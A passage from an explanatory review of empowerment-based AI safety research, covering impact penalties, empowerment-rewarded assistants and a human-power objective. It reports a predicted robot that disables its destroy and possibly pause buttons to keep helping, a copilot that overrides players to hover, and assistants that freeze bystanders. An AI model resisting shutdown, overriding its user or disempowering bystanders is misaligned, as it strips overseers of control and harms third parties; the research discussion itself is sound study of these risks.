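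The penalty can also miss control that the agent gains by learning. It compares two actions using the agent's current estimates of what it could achieve. If the robot discovers what a key is for, the estimates for both actions can rise together, so it gains practical control without being penalised. Freezing the estimates, as in SafeLife, leaves the agent with no reliable way to calculate penalties for the effects of things it discovers later.

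A curiosity reward can also work against the penalty. Suppose a robot would earn 3 bits by smashing an unfamiliar cup, and that this would halve the value of its auxiliary goals. With λ at 0.67, the penalty is only about 0.3, so the robot smashes the cup. The penalty protects the cup only if λ is above 6. But with λ at 6, a 10 per cent error in the robot's estimates can add a penalty of 0.6 to an ordinary, harmless move. The curiosity reward fades as the robot learns, and once each move earns less than 0.6, the robot should stand still, even if it has more to discover.

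The agent also needs experience before it can calculate the penalty. In the gridworlds, the agents that learned the auxiliary values explored at random for 4,000 of their 6,000 training episodes. A robot with a single life could break something irreplaceable during that phase, unless someone else explored for it, as Mentee's mentor did.

### Helping a person without guessing their goal

Another approach rewards the agent for someone else's control. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) added a person's empowerment to an assistant's reward so that the assistant could help without knowing what the person wanted. The first test used a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and only the assistant could move the blocks.

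With the person trapped in the centre, the assistant helped them reach their goal in all 100 trials, in an average of 4.8 steps. An assistant that tried to infer the goal from two candidates, one of them correct, also always succeeded and took only 2.6 steps. When neither candidate was correct, its success rate fell to 55 per cent because it sometimes put a block on the real goal.

Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site. A copilot that couldn't see the site adjusted each player's commands. For speed, the researchers replaced empowerment with a rough measure, the spread of positions the lander reached in ten random simulations. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time when the copilot was trained with this measure as a reward, and 17 per cent of the time when it was trained without it.

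The copilot had learned to keep the lander steady, but when the researchers gave the empowerment reward too much weight, it overrode the player and hovered. Hovering kept many positions within reach but prevented a landing. Because the copilot and player steered the same lander, rewarding the player's control also gave the copilot an incentive to keep control of it. Players rated their control higher with the empowerment copilot, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions asked.

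*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding assistants. The assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the important design decisions to the person.

### Human power as the robot's goal

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose making human power an AI system's whole objective. They measure a person's power in bits as

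W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

where V(g) is the person's chance of achieving goal g, allowing for human mistakes, and the sum covers many goals the person might have. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, has 0 bits, because 4 × (1/2)² is 1. Empowerment would be 1 bit in both cases. Squaring the chances makes reliable options count for more.

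The robot's reward at each moment depends on everyone's power:

U = −(Σ 2^(−W))^η

The sum is over people, and η is slightly above 1. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot removes one person's last choice, that person's term alone equals the earlier sum of 1, so no increase in the other person's power can make up for it.

Heitzig and Potham predict that the robot would often protect itself, even though the formula doesn't reward it for surviving. If it could disable both its pause and destroy buttons, it would generally disable only the destroy button, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone. If it considered itself very helpful, it might disable the pause button too. It might also gain more power than the people it served, for example by doing research that only it could fully understand. In these cases the robot would protect itself as a means to human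 power, so making it value human control instead of its own doesn't remove its instrumental reason to survive.

Their experiment was much simpler. A robot shared a small grid with one simulated person, who was behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Ji and colleagues' agent had also fetched a key, but to increase its own empowerment. The two rewards led both agents to acquire the same resource, although both teams had built a world in which the key was the obvious way to gain control.

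*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revises the formulas and derives them more fully from stated principles, but leaves further experiments to a companion paper.

### Bystanders

Helping one person gain control can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, placed an assistant, a user and a bystander in 5-by-5 grids with movable boxes. The user and bystander weren't competing, and the assistant's reward ignored the bystander. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

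They generated 100 layouts for each of four types of assistant. In each layout, they compared a reward for the user's empowerment with a reward based on inferring the user's goal. The bystander lost empowerment in the following share of layouts:

| What the assistant could do | Reward for user's empowerment | Reward based on user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
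| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Disempowerment was common under both rewards, but giving the assistant more abilities did not always make it worse. The large difference in the last row suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the reward. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so the assistant rewarded for empowerment had less reason to prevent those movements.

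The causes varied. Freezing a bystander who might get in the way looks like using control as a means to an end, much as hiders trapped seekers in hide-and-seek. In other layouts, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal, which could be a side effect of helping the user. Some assistants left a bystander trapped because freeing them didn't help the user.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In a separate set of 110 layouts, an assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106. The joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward as a result. The assistant also needs information about who is present and what each person can do, which is harder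 to get as more people enter the building.

### Agents that are curious and keep learning

None of these experiments tested an agent that was both curious and continually learning. The gridworld and SafeLife agents explored at random, without a curiosity reward, and trained in episodes. Du and colleagues' copilot kept learning while people played, but it had no curiosity reward and the game restarted after every crash. Research on language-model agents has a related gap, because most work on their irreversible actions tests finished models, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), although that paper's own experiments concern training.

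An experimenter could put a curious robot in a building with more spare batteries than it needed, let it learn without resets, and introduce the penalty halfway through. The experimenter could then compare how many batteries it took before and after to see whether the penalty reduced hoarding. They would also have to count the rooms it explored, because a robot that stopped moving would take no batteries.
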